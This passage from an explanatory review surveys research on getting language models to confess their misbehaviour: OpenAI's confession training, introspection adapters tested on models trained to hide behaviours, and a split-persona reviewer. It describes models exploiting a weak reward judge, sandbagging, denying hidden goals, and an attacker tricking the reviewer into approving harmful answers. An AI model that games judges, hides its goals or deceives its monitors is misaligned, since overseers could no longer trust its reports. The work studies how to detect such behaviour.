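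In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all answers on average. If it had misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess roughly 9 percent of its misbehaviour, but if it had misbehaved in only a tenth, that share would be 44 percent. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, so they were failures of competence.

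Another experiment tested whether a model would learn to fool the judge. OpenAI trained the model using a weak reward model it could deceive to score both its answers and its confessions. As the model learned to exploit this judge, its answers got worse while their scores improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. This is plausible when the misbehaviour has left traces, like the sentences that the model had labelled "(12)" and "(18)". To hide the wrong counts, the model would have had to contradict the text. A goal that hasn't yet affected any answer leaves no such evidence. The easiest account is then to deny having the goal, and a judge without access to the model's internals can't tell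 whether the denial is true.

The method therefore provides more evidence about a model's testimony on its conduct than about its testimony on its goals. It also requires no special access, because most violations are visible in an answer that both the model and an outsider can read. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls its later comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring preliminary. Another follow-up, *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, trains GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 agents to call a reporting tool while they are deceiving someone, so nobody has to question them afterwards.

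### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters are meant to make a model report behaviours it learned in training, which it can't read from its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a different behaviour. One copy adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that can be attached to any of these copies to make it describe its behaviour. A second training stage used direct preference optimisation to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

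Every copy gets the same adapter, so the adapter can't contain the answer for a particular copy. If two copies receive the same question and give different correct descriptions, the difference has to come from their own weights.

The test used the AuditBench models, which the adapter had never been trained on. An AI investigator could question each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 percent of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best of the older tools for looking inside the model. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, although the models had been trained not to confess.

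The experiment on the reward-model sycophant comes closest to testing whether a model can report its goal. In answer to 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had inferred from the others. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, the aim that tied the behaviours together. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it may not be able to report an aim behind many behaviours. Or the model may have no single state for the aim, only many separate habits that its makers describe as one goal.

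False positives are a serious weakness. Something like sandbagging (hiding abilities in tests) came up in 33.0 percent of answers from two models trained to do it, and in 15.8 percent of answers from misaligned models that didn't sandbag. If the prior probability of sandbagging were 10 percent, one such answer would raise it to only 19 percent. The adapter also often makes a model with none of the trained behaviours claim behaviours from the adapter's training set. This is worst for the original Llama model. A developer checking a model for accidental goals would face much the same problem.

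### A second persona that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) also uses an adapter, but switches it on only after the model has answered. With the adapter on, the model reviews its answer as an "honest persona". Because the adapter is off while the model answers, training the persona can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

To create training examples, Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task under two system prompts, one neutral and one encouraging a particular fault, such as flattery. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told which prompt produced each answer and wrote the reviews. They gave it this information because a persona trained on reviews that anyone could write from the answer alone would learn to imitate an outside reviewer.

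On the reward-model sycophant, the persona flagged 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3 percent of the others. Without the persona, the model admitted to none of the exploits. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the same answers flagged 46.1 percent and cleared 98.3 percent. If 10 percent of all answers exploited a bias, an answer the persona flagged would have a 70 percent chance of being one of them, and an answer it cleared would have a 0.4 percent chance.

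The ordinary Llama model wasn't a matched outsider for measuring this apparently large advantage, because it had never learned about the invented biases and had no training as a reviewer. The sycophant's training included documents about the biases, and the persona's reviews often mention a fictional Oxford study by name, which a model can only have learned from text. The persona may therefore have compared the answer on the page with what it remembered reading about itself, as another model could have done after reading the same documents.

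One variation in the design also gives no support to the idea that the persona reads out the model's activations. In some versions, the researchers kept the adapter off for the earlier conversation, so that the persona worked from the activations the model had when it answered. That should help if the persona reads out those activations, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0 percent to between 84.8 and 87.3 percent. This doesn't rule out readout, because the adapter may need to act on the earlier text to work well.

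The persona can also be tricked. In four test runs, an automated attacker that directly targeted the review needed an average of four attempts to make it approve a harmful answer. The persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented number as false, in which case even a perfectly honest persona would not know to report it.

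### Better access or more plausible answers?

Training on reports could help a model find information that it already had but couldn't put into words. It could also teach the model what a convincing confession looks like, but that is of little use for finding out the model's goals, because a convincing confession or denial can be false.

There is some good evidence that the training does more than teach plausible answers. Shenoy and colleagues found that a very small adapter on a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small can't hold much new knowledge about behaviour, so the information was probably already available in the models. In a harder test, they started from a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained the adapter on copies of it, without asking for that behaviour. The adapter still brought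 it out in 8 to 10 percent of answers. When they added the same behaviour after the adapter's training, the figure was 22 to 26 percent.

Li, Phuong and Tan found a sign of real honesty when they varied their training. They used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. One group of dialogues trained the model to call its wrong answers false, which is correct. The other trained it to call them true, which it apparently believed. Training on the correct verdicts did little for its honesty about hidden objectives, while training on its own beliefs restored much of the original training's effect. If the model had only been learning the form of a confession, both should have worked about equally well. It seems to have learned to output what it represents as true.

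Other results are better explained by the adapter giving plausible answers. Shenoy and colleagues found that the mix of behaviours in the adapter's training strongly affects what it reports. When the mix included a hundred copies with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, the adapter described the misaligned AuditBench behaviours in 25.6 percent of answers, down from 40.5 percent. The models being examined were the same, so part of each answer must reflect what the adapter had learned to expect of models in general.

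Dietz and colleagues tried to measure something similar. They swapped system prompts between conversations, so that an answer written under a neutral prompt appeared with one that encouraged a fault, and vice versa. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained to review its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on answers from a Qwen model. The second model had not written those answers, so it had no reasoning of its own behind them. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the first model's knowledge of its own reasoning. By this estimate, surface cues account for about half of the effect. But answers from Gemma and Qwen differ in other ways that could change how much a swapped prompt matters, and the researchers call the estimate approximate.

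How a model learned its behaviour also seems to matter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned their hidden behaviour from documents rather than from examples. A model trained on documents can retrieve the descriptions they contain, but one trained on examples needs some access to the disposition itself to report it. The goals that worry auditors most would arise by accident during reinforcement learning, where nobody writes a description of them.

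None of these groups has compared the audited model with an outside model trained on the same documents and the same number of labelled examples. Shenoy and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense. A second test would be to remove the hidden goal from the model, keep the documents about it, and check whether the confessions stop.

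An auditor could use a model's testimony even without these answers if they knew how often models with and without the goal deny it. Researchers can measure those rates only in models whose goals they planted themselves. Applying the rates to a new model assumes that its goals, if it has any, are as easy to find and put into words as planted ones. The closest experiment to such a case so far used the reward-model sycophant, which admitted many of its habits but never the aim behind them.
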